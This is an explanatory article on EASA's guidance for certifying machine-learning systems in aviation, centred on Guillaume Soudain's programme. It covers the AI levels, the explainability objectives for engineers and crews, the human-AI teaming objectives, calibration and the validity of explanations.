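# Guillaume Soudain and EASA on explainability, human factors and ethics for AI in aviation

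## Soudain's role and the status of EASA's guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), based in Cologne, certifies aircraft, approves aviation organisations and drafts the EU's safety rules for civil aviation. Since 2018 it has been working out how to approve systems that contain machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from training data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Guillaume Soudain manages the agency's artificial intelligence programme and is the named author of its main guidance on the subject, a 283-page document published in March 2024. It covers, among other topics, the explanations that engineers and pilots need from such systems, how people and AI share work, and ethics.

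Aviation authorities approve conventional software largely by tracing it to written requirements. Engineers write down what a system must do, break that into requirements for each part, and show that each piece of code meets its requirement. A neural network that finds the runway in a camera image can't be traced this way, because its engineers chose the images and the training method but wrote no rule for what a runway looks like. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September that the performance of such a system depends heavily on its data, and that a chain of requirements may not fully describe its behaviour. An applicant (the organisation that asks an authority to approve a system) therefore has to provide another kind of evidence, and much of EASA's guidance is about what that evidence should be.

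Soudain was a software specialist at the agency when this work began. *EASA AI Roadmap 1.0* (Soudain, 2020) lists Soudain as both software senior expert and AI project manager. The project has since become a programme. *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a talk Soudain gave before July 2024, set out five projects under one programme manager. Renee Pelchen-Medwed leads human factors and explainability, Ines Berlenga leads the ethics-based assessment, and François Triboulet leads AI assurance, safety and cybersecurity. All three presented their parts at the agency's AI Days conference in August 2025, where EASA (2025) listed Soudain as programme manager.

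EASA's pages confirm the post up to 4 September 2025. In April 2026 EUROCAE (2026), the European body that writes technical standards for aviation equipment, listed Soudain as an EASA speaker on a panel about the first AI standard, but gave no job title. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, a news brief on a June 2026 consultation, still gives Soudain's title as AI programme manager, though in a background note on earlier remarks.

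The front pages of the 2024 guidance list Soudain as author, Triboulet as reviewer and Alain Leroy, EASA's chief engineer, as approver. An earlier draft also went through a public consultation, which by Soudain's count drew 900 comments from 34 stakeholders, 49% of them from industry and 4% from airlines. The text is therefore the agency's position, and no particular line can be assumed to be Soudain's personal opinion.

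Soudain's public comments are more general. When EASA (2025) released a survey of aviation professionals on the ethics of AI, Soudain said that AI offers great opportunities for safety and efficiency "but trust is critical", and called for a regulatory framework that protects citizens while leaving room for innovation. On explainability, Soudain's slides describe the task as "coping with limits" in how far people can predict and explain an AI application. This is a fairly modest aim, since the limits remain and the applicant has to manage them. On the human role, the slides list shared authority between people and AI as a concern and put a question mark beside fully autonomous AI, which EASA would take up later, and only if it proves acceptable under the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act. Slide headings are weak evidence of a person's considered views.

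Soudain told a Toulouse conference that EASA's framework made it possible to certify a first AI system of the simplest kind in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). According to CAPA, he also said that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, with a continuous safety assessment once in service.

### The documents and their legal weight

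EASA set up an AI task force in October 2018 and published its first AI roadmap in February 2020. In December 2021 it published Concept Paper Issue 01 to give applicants an early view of what it would likely expect of Level 1 systems, which assist a person. *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (May 2023) extended the plan to more kinds of AI. Issue 02 of the concept paper, published in March 2024, refines the Level 1 guidance and adds guidance for Level 2 systems, which can act on their own under a person's oversight.

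None of these documents is law. The roadmap is a plan, published for information only. Issue 02 goes further by setting numbered objectives for applicants and, for many of these objectives, giving an "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's provisional account of how to meet them. But EASA cautions that the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", and does not guarantee that an applicant who follows it will obtain approval.

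Parts of the guidance can still become binding on individual projects. When a design has features that the existing certification specifications do not cover, EASA can write a special condition for it, which the applicant must meet. In the foreword to the 2023 roadmap, Patrick Ky, then EASA's executive director, wrote that the agency was already applying its concept papers to certification projects in this way. So although applicants can in principle ignore Issue 02, they are quite likely to find parts of it in the certification file.

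EASA is developing general rules through a separate rulemaking task, RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, use Issue 02 as the basis and list seventeen regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from airworthiness to controller licensing and ground handling. EASA published the first draft on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), the draft covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven systems, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026.

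EASA had not yet issued that second proposal, which is to adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation, in September 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first proposal had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded to them.

On 3 June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 (advanced automation), reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) and symbolic AI, which reasons over an explicit store of knowledge. As a draft of a non-binding paper, it has the least legal weight of anything on this list, but it is the best guide to where EASA is heading.

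The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. As adopted, it set 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 as the starting dates for most of its rules on high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. These dates matter less for a cockpit system, because the Act applies to aviation through Article 108. That article amends EASA's founding law, the Basic Regulation, so that future aviation rules must take the high-risk requirements into account. Until such rules exist, EASA offers Issue 02 as a general-purpose tool for preparing an approval.

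### Four building blocks and three levels

EASA groups the objectives of Issue 02 into four building blocks. Every applicant starts with the first, trustworthiness analysis, which involves describing the system and its purpose, then assessing its safety, information security and ethics. The ethics assessment adapts ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. Safety and security assessments are already mandatory in aviation, and Issue 02 only supplements them for AI.

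The next block, AI assurance, includes the substitute for the paper trail. Its core is learning assurance, which consists of planned, systematic actions to show with adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting system has to meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, handle data that was not used in training, and stay robust. This block also covers explanations for engineers, authorities and investigators, and the recording of data in service.

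The third block, human factors for AI, covers explanations for the end user (the pilot, controller or maintenance engineer who works with the system) and the division of work between person and machine. It developed from a block in EASA's first roadmap that covered only explainability. While drafting its guidance, EASA came to think that engineers and pilots need different things from an explanation, so it moved explanations for engineers into AI assurance. The last block, AI safety risk mitigation, exists because the other two technical blocks may not be enough. EASA accepts that developers cannot always open a model's "black box" far enough to meet every objective, and the applicant must then deal with the remaining risk.

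How much of this applies depends partly on the system's AI level, and the levels turn on who decides and who acts. Take an aircraft taxiing to the runway at night. A system at Level 1A, human augmentation, might mark the edges of the taxiway on a display. At Level 1B it would go on to suggest something, say the next turn, and the pilots would decide and steer. At Level 2A, cooperation, the system steers along the route the crew wants while the pilots watch and can take over at any moment. At Level 2B, collaboration, it shares the job of reaching the runway, so that on finding a taxiway closed it might work out a detour together with the pilots and carry out part of it. (Issue 02 includes a real auto-taxi project, which EASA studied with Boeing.)

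EASA defines Level 3 in Issue 02, although the level is outside that document's scope. At Level 3A the system has full authority to decide and act, and a person safeguards it from a distance. At Level 3B nobody supervises it. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters for accountability. Up to Level 2B the end user keeps full oversight and remains accountable for the operation, so EASA considers that existing practice on accountability can stand, but it does not assume this for Level 3.

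EASA's names for the levels have changed since 2024. Issue 02 uses "human-AI teaming" for the whole of Level 2. In June 2026 EASA called that level "human-AI cooperation and collaboration". According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, "teaming" now refers only to Level 2B. EASA's September 2026 paper also describes a new Level 0, "non-decisional information automation", for AI that gathers and analyses information without direct contact with an end user or a link to decisions. A program that sifts sensor data in the background would be an example. The roadmap has four levels according to the September paper, but three according to Issue 02. A level's name can therefore mean different things in EASA documents from different years.

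### How the demands grow with the risk

Chapter D of Issue 02 adjusts the objectives according to AI level and criticality. The AI level determines which objectives apply. For example, an objective about dividing tasks between pilot and system makes sense at Level 2 but has little relevance at Level 1A. The higher the criticality, the more the applicant has to show. Aviation already measures criticality with assurance levels. For aircraft, these run from A, for parts whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, for parts with no effect on safety. Air traffic systems have similar scales, with 1 as the most critical level.

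The exception is the trustworthiness analysis, which EASA wants in full for every application, so even the maker of a minor Level 1A aid has to do the ethics-based assessment. Elsewhere the agency has kept to proportionality and extended it to software tools that approved organisations use. EASA wrote in 2026 that an AI-based tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently checks everything it produces, but that it does need one if people rely on its unchecked output in safety-related work.

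Issue 02 limits how critical a machine-learning component can be. For supervised learning, where a model trains on labelled examples, EASA would not at first accept components with parts at assurance levels A or B, the most critical levels, or at the equivalent levels for air traffic systems. For unsupervised learning, which works without labels, it would accept only level D. Applicants also may not lower the assurance level of a part inside a machine-learning component, although designers of conventional systems can sometimes do so when redundancy covers for the failure of one part.

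EASA gives two reasons for the ceiling on supervised learning. Operational experience was limited, and some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels had no anticipated means of compliance yet. Methods for unsupervised learning were even less mature, and EASA cites generalisation bounds as an example. These are mathematical guarantees that, with a stated probability, a model's error on new data will exceed its error on the sample by no more than a stated margin.

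Testing alone could not fill the gap. For large aeroplanes, regulators want catastrophic system failures to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate *p* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is about *e*^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To show the required rate with 95% confidence by testing alone, an applicant would need about three billion hours without a failure. For conventional software, authorities accept the paper trail instead of those hours. Learned software needs a substitute for that paper trail, and in 2024 EASA did not have a complete one for levels A and B.

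EASA said it would revisit the ceiling as experience grew, and the 2026 draft changes some of the rules around it. According to mefby, an applicant who can show that an AI system makes operations safer overall could get a reduction of one assurance level. A dedicated EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. This is a change of approach, because certification has traditionally been based on what happens when a part fails, with no credit for accidents the part might prevent.

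EASA also warns in Issue 02 that current AI and machine-learning technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives. It presents the guidance as preparation for systems that industry expects to build, and the worked examples in the annex apply the objectives only in part. Models have become far more capable since the warning was published in March 2024, but the objectives require evidence about how a model behaves, and greater capability does not by itself provide that evidence.

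## Explanations for engineers and explanations for pilots and controllers

The people who build a machine-learning system and the people who work with it both need to know how it reaches its results, but they need different explanations. An engineer fixing a runway detector may want to see which pixels affected its output, while a pilot about to land needs to know whether the runway is really there. EASA's definition of explainability covers both cases, describing it as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, about how a machine-learning application produces its results.

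EASA lists four groups who need explanations: developers, approving authorities, the end users who operate the system, and those who analyse its behaviour afterwards, such as accident investigators. Developers, authorities and investigators want much the same thing, which is enough detail about the model's inner workings to find its limits, its biases and the kinds of input on which it performs badly. End users want explanations that fit their task and help them anticipate what the system will do. EASA therefore separates development explainability (in full, "development and post-ops explainability") from operational explainability.

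The kind of explanation needed depends more on the task than on the person. A maintenance engineer who uses an AI tool to find cracks in a wing is that tool's end user, but needs the detailed kind of explanation when asked why a cockpit system went wrong.

### What engineers, authorities and investigators need

Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 cover development explainability. EASA expects them to matter at every AI level, but how much an applicant has to do depends on the system's criticality. The applicant lists everyone other than end users who needs explanations, with their roles and expected expertise (EXP-01), and describes what each of them needs (EXP-02). At a minimum, the explanations should help confirm the link between inputs and outputs, detect bias left over after training, and show that the model has no unintended behaviours.

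Under EXP-03, the applicant should identify and document the methods that will meet those needs. Some methods explain the model as a whole. For networks that process images, engineers can display the small visual patterns that parts of the network respond to, or search for the input that activates a given part most strongly. Other methods explain a single output. A local approximation is a simple formula fitted to approximate the network's output for inputs close to the one being explained. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that affected the result. In its simplest form, the map shows |∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ|, where *S* is the network's score for "helicopter" and *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*. This is how fast the score changes as that pixel's brightness changes.

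These methods can expose errors that an accuracy figure does not reveal. Daedalean, a Swiss company developing a camera-based system to detect other aircraft, studied explainability with EASA in a ten-month project. According to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*, a network trained to detect aircraft identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose tall rotor pylon has roughly the triangular outline of a cone. The network had apparently learned to identify helicopters by this shape, which worked well enough until a different object had the same shape.

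An engineer can test that diagnosis by editing pictures. If the model relies on the pylon, painting it out of an R66 photograph should lower the helicopter score, and adding a similar triangle to an empty scene should raise it. The engineer would then add more varied training data and test the model again. Aviation Week reported a related lesson from the project, that developers have to identify the system's operating space correctly for the model to learn the right behaviour.

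Explanation methods help before approval, but the system also needs to show in flight when its output may be wrong. Under EXP-04, the system should indicate confidence in its output, based on measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty. This figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. If a traffic detector reports 200 aircraft, each with 90% confidence, about 180 should be real. If only 150 are, the detector is right 75% of the time, and its stated confidence is 15 percentage points too high.

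A detector's stated confidence can be right on average but wrong in particular conditions. Suppose 180 of the 200 detections are real, 98 out of 100 in clear air and 82 out of 100 in haze. The stated 90% is right overall, but it is eight points too high in haze, when pilots can least check for themselves. With 100 detections and a true rate of 90%, the standard error is three points, so a gap of eight is unlikely to be luck. An applicant would therefore have to check calibration separately for each important condition. This takes a lot of data when the stated confidence is high. Confirming a figure of 99% to within half a point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,500 cases.

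Under EXP-05, EXP-06 and EXP-07, the system should monitor whether its inputs stay inside the operational design domain (the range of conditions for which developers designed the machine-learning part and assured its performance), its outputs stay within performance limits, and its confidence stays at the specified level. EXP-08 adds the monitoring results to the list of data to record.

The input check has to cover the distribution of inputs as well as their range. A photograph of a cone can have ordinary brightness, distance and viewing angle, so a check on those ranges would let it through. The monitor also depends on how well developers define the domain it checks against, and they have had little help with this. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint, proposes a tabular language for defining the domain because EASA prescribes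 no tools or processes. Applied to an airborne collision-avoidance system, the language produced a more detailed domain than earlier attempts at the same problem. This shows that the task is feasible for one well-studied system, but the inputs to a camera looking at the open sky are far less orderly.

The last objective in this group, EXP-09, is about records. EASA expects airlines to use them to monitor the system's everyday safety, and the applicant to use them to look for drift, such as a gradual shift in the inputs away from what the designers assumed. Accident investigators would use them to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and find when the system and its user stopped working well together. This may require recordings of speech or even images of what the user did at a workstation. Airborne systems need a crashworthy memory for these investigations.

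Even a complete record shows only what went into the network and what came out. To find out why the network produced that output, investigators would have to run the recorded inputs through the same version of the model and apply the methods from EXP-03. EASA's first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, would make that easier. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, they don't allow a certified system to keep learning in service, so the model changes only through controlled and documented updates.

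### What the crew needs

Operational explainability starts at Level 1B, where systems begin to make recommendations. EASA sees no need for special explanations at Level 1A, because people use those systems much as they use existing ones, and Level 3B has no end user to receive them. For the levels in between, EASA asks the applicant in EXP-10 to determine what needs explaining for each output.

To make explanations something an authority can assess, EASA gives them five attributes:

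- **Understandability** (EXP-11): the user can take in the explanation clearly and without ambiguity.
- **Relevance** (EXP-12): the user can judge from it whether the decision or action is appropriate.
- **Level of abstraction** (EXP-13 and EXP-14): the amount of detail suits the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their general trust in the system.
- **Timeliness** (EXP-15 and EXP-16): the explanation comes when it is useful, and the user can ask for more.
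- **Validity** (EXP-17): the applicant ensures that the explanation is valid.

One of EASA's examples of a Level 1B system is an assistant that recommends where to divert. Kairós Aeroespacial is building a similar cockpit system called FOR-DEC AI, which was among ten finalists in an EASA competition, AVweb reported in September 2026. It helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says it makes its reasoning traceable and the pilot still makes the decisions.

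In an invented example, thunderstorms close the destination, and the crew can reach airport A in 25 minutes or airport B in 40. They would land with 65 minutes of fuel left at A or 50 at B. The assistant recommends B because the forecast crosswind at A will exceed the airline's limit by the time they arrive.

Pilots get part of the explanation before the flight, when they learn in training how a system works. EASA calls this knowledge "latent explainability". Pilots later use it to interpret the system's behaviour. For this assistant, they would learn which weather and airport data it uses, and whether the airline has set it to prefer airports where the airline has ground staff.

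Before the crew decides, the display should show the recommended airport, B, along with the crosswind problem at A, the fuel remaining at each airport, and the source and age of the weather reports. EASA's list of what an explanation might contain also includes the goal of the recommendation and any trade-off behind it, so if the assistant weighed safety margins against the cost of rebooking passengers, the crew should be able to find that out. If a controller has just told the crew that B has closed its long runway, and the display shows that the assistant's airport data is an hour old, the pilots have a specific reason to reject the advice.

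Once the crew has chosen airport B and turned towards it, the useful information is whatever affects the rest of the flight, such as a change in the wind that makes airport A the better choice again. After landing, or in a quiet moment on the way, the pilots can ask which other airports the assistant ruled out and how much each factor counted. A system that acts on its own has to give more notice. EASA's example is a system that lowers the undercarriage. It should tell the crew first because lowering the undercarriage changes how the aircraft flies.

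Now suppose there is smoke in the cabin. The display should show the nearest suitable airport, the runway, the time to reach it and anything that could make landing there unsafe. It can leave out the rebooking costs, the comparison with other airports and the background on training data. EASA's advice for this situation isn't quite consistent. It recommends concise explanations when time is critical in its guidance on abstraction, but sees no need for a real-time explanation in its guidance on timeliness. Showing one short reason on the display and making the rest available later seems a sensible way to reconcile the two.

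Short explanations give the crew less to judge a recommendation by, though. Under EXP-12, the crew is supposed to judge the recommendation by its explanation, and a crew with smoke in the cabin can hardly do that. They have to rely on what they learned beforehand and on the system being right, so the applicant has to prove more about the recommendation itself when the explanation is shorter.

The designer can set a default level of detail for explanations, users can choose their own, or the system can adjust it to the situation within preset limits. At every level of detail, EXP-19 requires the system to inform users of unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act, and EXP-18 requires training and procedures for handling the alerts. Both requirements matter because an AI system at the edge of its design domain may stop answering or may offer made-up solutions without disclosing that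 they are made up, as the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale.

Authorities could check much of this in a simulator. They could give the assistant an outdated runway report, so that it recommends a closed airport, and compare how many crews notice the error with and without the explanation on the display. If the numbers are about the same, the explanation isn't doing what EXP-12 calls for, even if pilots say it is clear.

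### Whether an explanation is valid

The simulator test can't establish whether the explanation is true. EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure the validity of every explanation relevant to the user's tasks. EASA provides an anticipated means of compliance for each of the other four attributes, but Issue 02 has only one sentence on validity and doesn't indicate how to comply.

"Valid" could mean at least two things. An explanation might be faithful to the model, giving the factors that produced the output, or it might be correct about the world. For the network that mistook a cone for a helicopter, a map highlighting the triangle would be a faithful explanation of a wrong result. In the diversion case, "B has a long runway" might be true even though the model chose B because the airline usually diverts there. The crew would have no way to notice the mismatch, since every fact on the display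 would be correct.

Faithfulness is hard to achieve even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the assistant's model subtracts two points from an airport's score for every knot of crosswind on a wet runway, and nothing on a dry one. On a dry day, a local approximation gives crosswind a weight of zero, which is accurate as long as the runway stays dry. If rain then wets the runway during an 18-knot crosswind, the airport loses 36 points. Pilots who had concluded from the display that crosswind doesn't affect the score would not expect the drop.

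Some saliency maps have failed a more basic test of whether they depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer, Muelly and colleagues took trained image classifiers and replaced their learned weights with random values, layer by layer, which destroyed what the networks had learned. A map that reflects the model's reasoning should then change completely. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, stayed much the same when the researchers randomized the higher layers. Those maps largely highlighted edges in the image, so they could look convincing whatever the network had learned. The experiment is old and covers only image classifiers, and a map that passes the test can still mislead.

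An applicant could go further and remove from the input whatever the explanation presents as important. If the assistant's display gives crosswind as the reason for rejecting A, setting the crosswind to zero should improve A's score, and the applicant could repeat this over thousands of recorded cases. The test is less reliable with images, because blacking out part of a picture creates an input unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Issue 02 also sets no threshold for how often an explanation may fail before it counts as invalid, so someone would have to choose one.

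EASA's framework answers part of this problem by treating learning assurance as a prerequisite. It states that without confidence in the model's performance, "AI explainability is impractical". The case for approval therefore rests first on evidence about the data, the training and the tests, rather than on saliency maps. The risk-mitigation block addresses whatever remains opaque after that.

This is a reasonable answer where the explanations are for engineers. If a saliency map misleads them, they mostly just lose time, because they still have the test results. It works less well for pilots. A crew that uses an explanation to decide whether to follow a recommendation is relying on the explanation too, and good evidence about the recommendations doesn't show that the displayed reasons are the real ones. An applicant would probably do best to treat the explanation as a separate output with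 its own requirements and tests. It could also limit the display to things that conventional software can compute and check, such as fuel, wind limits and the age of a weather report. The crew would then have less insight into the model, but they could depend on what they saw.

Conventional software checks can reduce the need to understand a neural network. The preprint *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* describes such a design for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system whose precalculated tables are too large to store easily on certified avionics hardware. Neural networks can compress the tables but introduce errors, so researchers proposed a hybrid called Safety Net, which saves memory and still ensures that the data is correct. Few systems have a complete table of correct answers to check against. A diversion assistant doesn't, but conventional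 software could still verify that the runway it recommends is long enough.

The pilots' association wants a stricter rule than EASA's. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation, and that calling something AI doesn't justify a lower level of understanding. EASA is willing to accept some opacity if the applicant limits the consequences. They disagree about whether evidence of how a system behaves can replace an understanding of how it works. EASA's position looks defensible for a Level 1 aid whose advice pilots can check, but it gets harder to defend as systems gain authority and pilots have less time to check them.

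### The draft rules and the industry standard

NPA 2025-07 moves explainability from guidance into proposed regulation. Halldale quotes EASA as calling operational explainability and human-centred design key elements for ensuring that operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely. Understanding a system's limitations is a more modest aim than understanding how it produced each result, and it is easier to check. The framework also covers unintended behaviour, uncertain results and inputs from outside the intended domain, and it requires traceable records for oversight and investigations.

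EASA's September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities has a similar emphasis. It describes transparency and explainability as the information people need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level that fits the safety and operational context. An applicant could write much of this down before the system enters service. The paper is a short summary for other regulators, so its wording alone doesn't show that EASA has changed its policy.

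EASA said in 2024 that it would complete the missing means of compliance with the help of research, certification projects and industry standards. It singled out MLEAP, an EU-funded project on approving machine-learning applications. The topics EASA lists for MLEAP are the foundations of learning assurance, namely generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness. They don't include the validity of explanations.

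EUROCAE and SAE, the American-based engineering standards body, are jointly developing the standard EASA was waiting for, as ED-324 and ARP6983. The preprint *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* describes it as a process for certifying and approving AI in safety-related products, based on a notion of the design domain similar to EASA's. In November 2025, the preprint gave 2026 as the expected year of first publication. A shared definition of the domain would help most with the input monitoring in EXP-05.

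The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) have published TS 6254, a more general technical specification of approaches for meeting the explainability objectives of different groups, from researchers and industry to policymakers and end users. An applicant could use it to choose methods for EXP-03, but would still have to show EASA that the chosen method accurately explains the particular model on the aircraft.

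## Human-AI teaming and workload

A diversion assistant advises the crew, who do the flying. At Level 2 the system does part of the flying, so its designers also have to decide how the pilot and the system divide tasks and monitor each other. EASA wrote 34 human-factors objectives, HF-01 to HF-34, mostly for this kind of human-AI teaming.

### Cooperation and collaboration

In cooperation (Level 2A), the system helps a person reach their own goal. The designers fix the division of tasks beforehand, and the system reports back on what it decides and does. In collaboration (Level 2B), the person and the system work towards a common goal, share their understanding of the situation, and can change the strategy and the division of tasks as they go. Collaboration requires communication, which matters little in cooperation.

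The step from 2A to 2B may be the more important one. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, places the critical threshold there. AI up to 2A is arguably just more automation, while 2B is unlike anything in today's airliner cockpits.

EASA uses a descent as an example of collaboration between a pilot and an AI system. The goal is to manage the flight profile. The system controls the speed with the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude (the angle at which it points) and trim. Either can do a given task, but they never both do it at the same time.

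The allocation scheme is the full set of tasks that the person or the system could take on, and the allocation pattern is the set that the system has at a given moment. In EASA's example, a system that manages altitude might have a scheme limited to the flaps, the horizontal control surfaces, the thrust and the autopilot settings. Its pattern might include only speed in the cruise, and add flaps, ailerons and attitude in the initial climb. Designers fix the scheme at both level 2A and level 2B. They also fix the patterns in advance at 2A, but at 2B the pattern can change during the flight.

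The descent shows why it might have to change. Controlling speed and controlling attitude are different tasks, but they affect each other. Along the flight path, an aircraft accelerates at about *g*(sin *γ* − (*D* − *T*)/*W*), where *γ* is the angle of descent, *D* the drag, *T* the thrust and *W* the weight. Suppose that (*D* − *T*)/*W* is 1/17 at idle thrust, so that the aircraft holds its speed in a descent of about 3.4 degrees. If the pilot steepens the descent to 5 degrees, the aircraft gains about 30 knots a minute unless the system extends the airbrakes. If the airbrakes can raise the 1/17 by half, they are just enough to hold the speed at 5 degrees. At 6 degrees, the aircraft gains nearly 20 knots a minute even though the system has done everything its tasks allow.

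A 2A system can then only report that it can't hold the speed, while a 2B system could propose a shallower descent or offer to take over the attitude temporarily. So even a clear division of tasks needs some communication about side effects.

Real designs don't fit the levels perfectly. The auto-taxi system that EASA studied with Boeing plans a route, asks the pilot to approve it and then steers. The pilot can override it at every point except when it reads the taxi clearance back to ground control, which it does without anyone's approval. In its paper, EASA accepts that this is partial authority, which belongs to 2B, but still classifies the system as 2A because it fits that level in every other respect. That seems too lenient. Controllers use the readback to discover whether a crew has misheard a clearance, and a correct readback by the machine doesn't show that the pilots know where they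 are going.

### What a collaborating system has to do

When EASA wrote its collaboration objectives, HF-01 to HF-09, it had no convincing Level 2 product to test them on, so it invented Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for a single-pilot airliner. In the scenario, the aircraft is descending at about 10,000 feet on a flight from Paris to Frankfurt when the automatic flight controls fail and the autopilot disconnects. The pilot has to fly by hand until landing, while Proxima helps with navigation, radio calls and fault-handling.

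Proxima first needs a "situation representation" (HF-01), a term EASA chose so as not to personify the machine. This is data on the aircraft, its surroundings and the pilot, processed so that the system can project the near future. The system should use it to improve the pilot's awareness (HF-02) by giving information that suits the phase of flight and the current task.

HF-03 adds shared situation awareness. EASA wants the shared picture of the situation to reflect the user's, and the system to be able to change its own picture when the user asks. This helps when the pilot has seen something the sensors missed, but if the pilot is mistaken, the system might discard the data that would expose the mistake. A careful designer would store the pilot's correction alongside the sensor reading.

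HF-04 covers cross-checks. Aviation has long required a second person to confirm certain actions, which catches errors and keeps that person informed. Where procedures call for such a check, the system should request it from the user early enough for the user to step in.

HF-05 addresses what psychologists call cognitive tunnelling, in which an overloaded person fixes on one solution and stops considering others. If Proxima's pilot continues with a tight arrival while struggling to fly by hand, the system should propose an alternative, such as a longer approach, and compare the two in time, distance and workload. It also has to be able to accept the pilot's refusal. HF-08 extends this to any disagreement about strategy, and has the system choose which arguments to present and whether to speak or display them.

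When something fails, the system should identify the problem, its root cause, a solution and the consequences (HF-06), and consider the user's arguments. In EASA's air traffic control example, a system that gives clearances by voice should detect that a transmitter has failed and that no aircraft is receiving its messages. If the solution is to switch the system off, it should tell the user what will be lost.

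HF-07, the most ambitious of the nine, has the system detect when a user under time pressure is making poor decisions, then alert and assist them. HF-09 covers reassigning tasks. A pilot might hand over the radio for the rest of the flight, or ask for a single check while talking to a controller.

### Speech and gestures

Pilots and controllers already work largely by voice, so EASA devotes HF-10 to HF-16 to spoken language. A system that uses ordinary speech should acknowledge what the user wants and detect and resolve the user's probable misunderstandings. It should also wait its turn to speak unless the message is urgent. HF-15 requires it to tell users its capabilities and limits, because people tend to expect too much of a machine that talks like a person.

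The alternative is procedural language, which has a small vocabulary and a strict word order, like radio calls. It is less likely to be misinterpreted, but users have to remember the commands. HF-17 to HF-20 deal with gestures, which should be intuitive, such as pointing a finger up for a climb. The system should ignore unintentional gestures.

The last group, HF-21 to HF-25, covers switching between communication channels. Users must be able to turn ordinary speech off and get the same information another way, so a mute button isn't enough. EASA's advice on when to switch is a bit inconsistent. Under HF-21 it says procedural language is not an alternative when noise or a strained voice degrades recognition, but under HF-23 it recommends procedural language when performance degrades. The right choice probably depends on the cause, since the stricter wording of procedural language helps with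 ambiguity, while a screen or keyboard helps with noise.

### Errors, failures and the missing workload objective

EASA expects more errors of commission, where a user acts on a wrong output without examining it, as systems move from Level 1B to 2B. It also expects errors of omission, where the user thinks the system is responsible for a task that belongs to the user. Reallocating tasks between the user and the system during flight makes errors of omission easier to make.

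Applicants should minimise errors caused by poor design (HF-26), mainly by studying users' needs and testing with a wide range of users. HF-27 covers teamwork errors, which EASA groups under "human-AI resource management", named after the training in communication and teamwork that airline crews receive. The system has to show clearly and exhaustively which tasks are its own and which are the user's. It should also tolerate users' errors (HF-28), give users a chance to detect them (HF-29) and inform users when it detects one (HF-30).

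When the system itself fails, HF-31 to HF-33 call for a diagnosis, a proposed solution and help in carrying it out. HF-34 also calls for the system to tell users that it logs failures. A faulty system may diagnose itself poorly, so an applicant would do well to assign diagnosis to a separate monitor.

EASA lists "workload management" among the themes that its human-factors section covers "through dedicated objectives", but none of the section's 34 objectives is dedicated to it. Workload appears only in the commentary and the means of compliance, for instance as a factor that should influence whether the system speaks or uses a display. An applicant could therefore address every human-factors objective without showing that the system reduces the pilot's workload.

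### Judging a pilot's decision

Proxima has incomplete data on what the pilot knows, a difficulty for HF-07 that EASA partly acknowledges. EASA accepts in the text of HF-07 that people can judge a decision only by the information the decision-maker had and the goals at stake. Proxima has data on what the displays show and, through eye tracking, on where the pilot has looked, but not on a smell of burning or a remark from the cabin crew. A pilot can also look at a number without taking it in.

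Suppose a pilot who is short of fuel abandons a stable approach at 800 feet. All the system's data support landing, but the pilot has seen a vehicle on the runway. An alert about poor decision-making would be wrong and badly timed. Now suppose another pilot misses the latest wind report and continues an approach with a 14-knot tailwind when the limit is 10. The system can simply display the wind and the limit. To make HF-07 workable, the system should look for facts the user has probably missed and leave the judgement to the user.

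False alarms are the other problem. Suppose one time-critical decision in 200 is really poor, and a system detects 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of sound decisions. These rates are invented, but would be quite good for such a hard task. In 10,000 decisions, the system would flag 45 of the 50 poor ones and about 500 sound ones, so eleven alerts in twelve would be false. Pilots would soon learn to ignore the alerts. EASA observes that most decisions needn't be perfect, since later ones can correct them where time allows. A designer could therefore cut the number of alerts by reserving them for decisions that will soon be irreversible.

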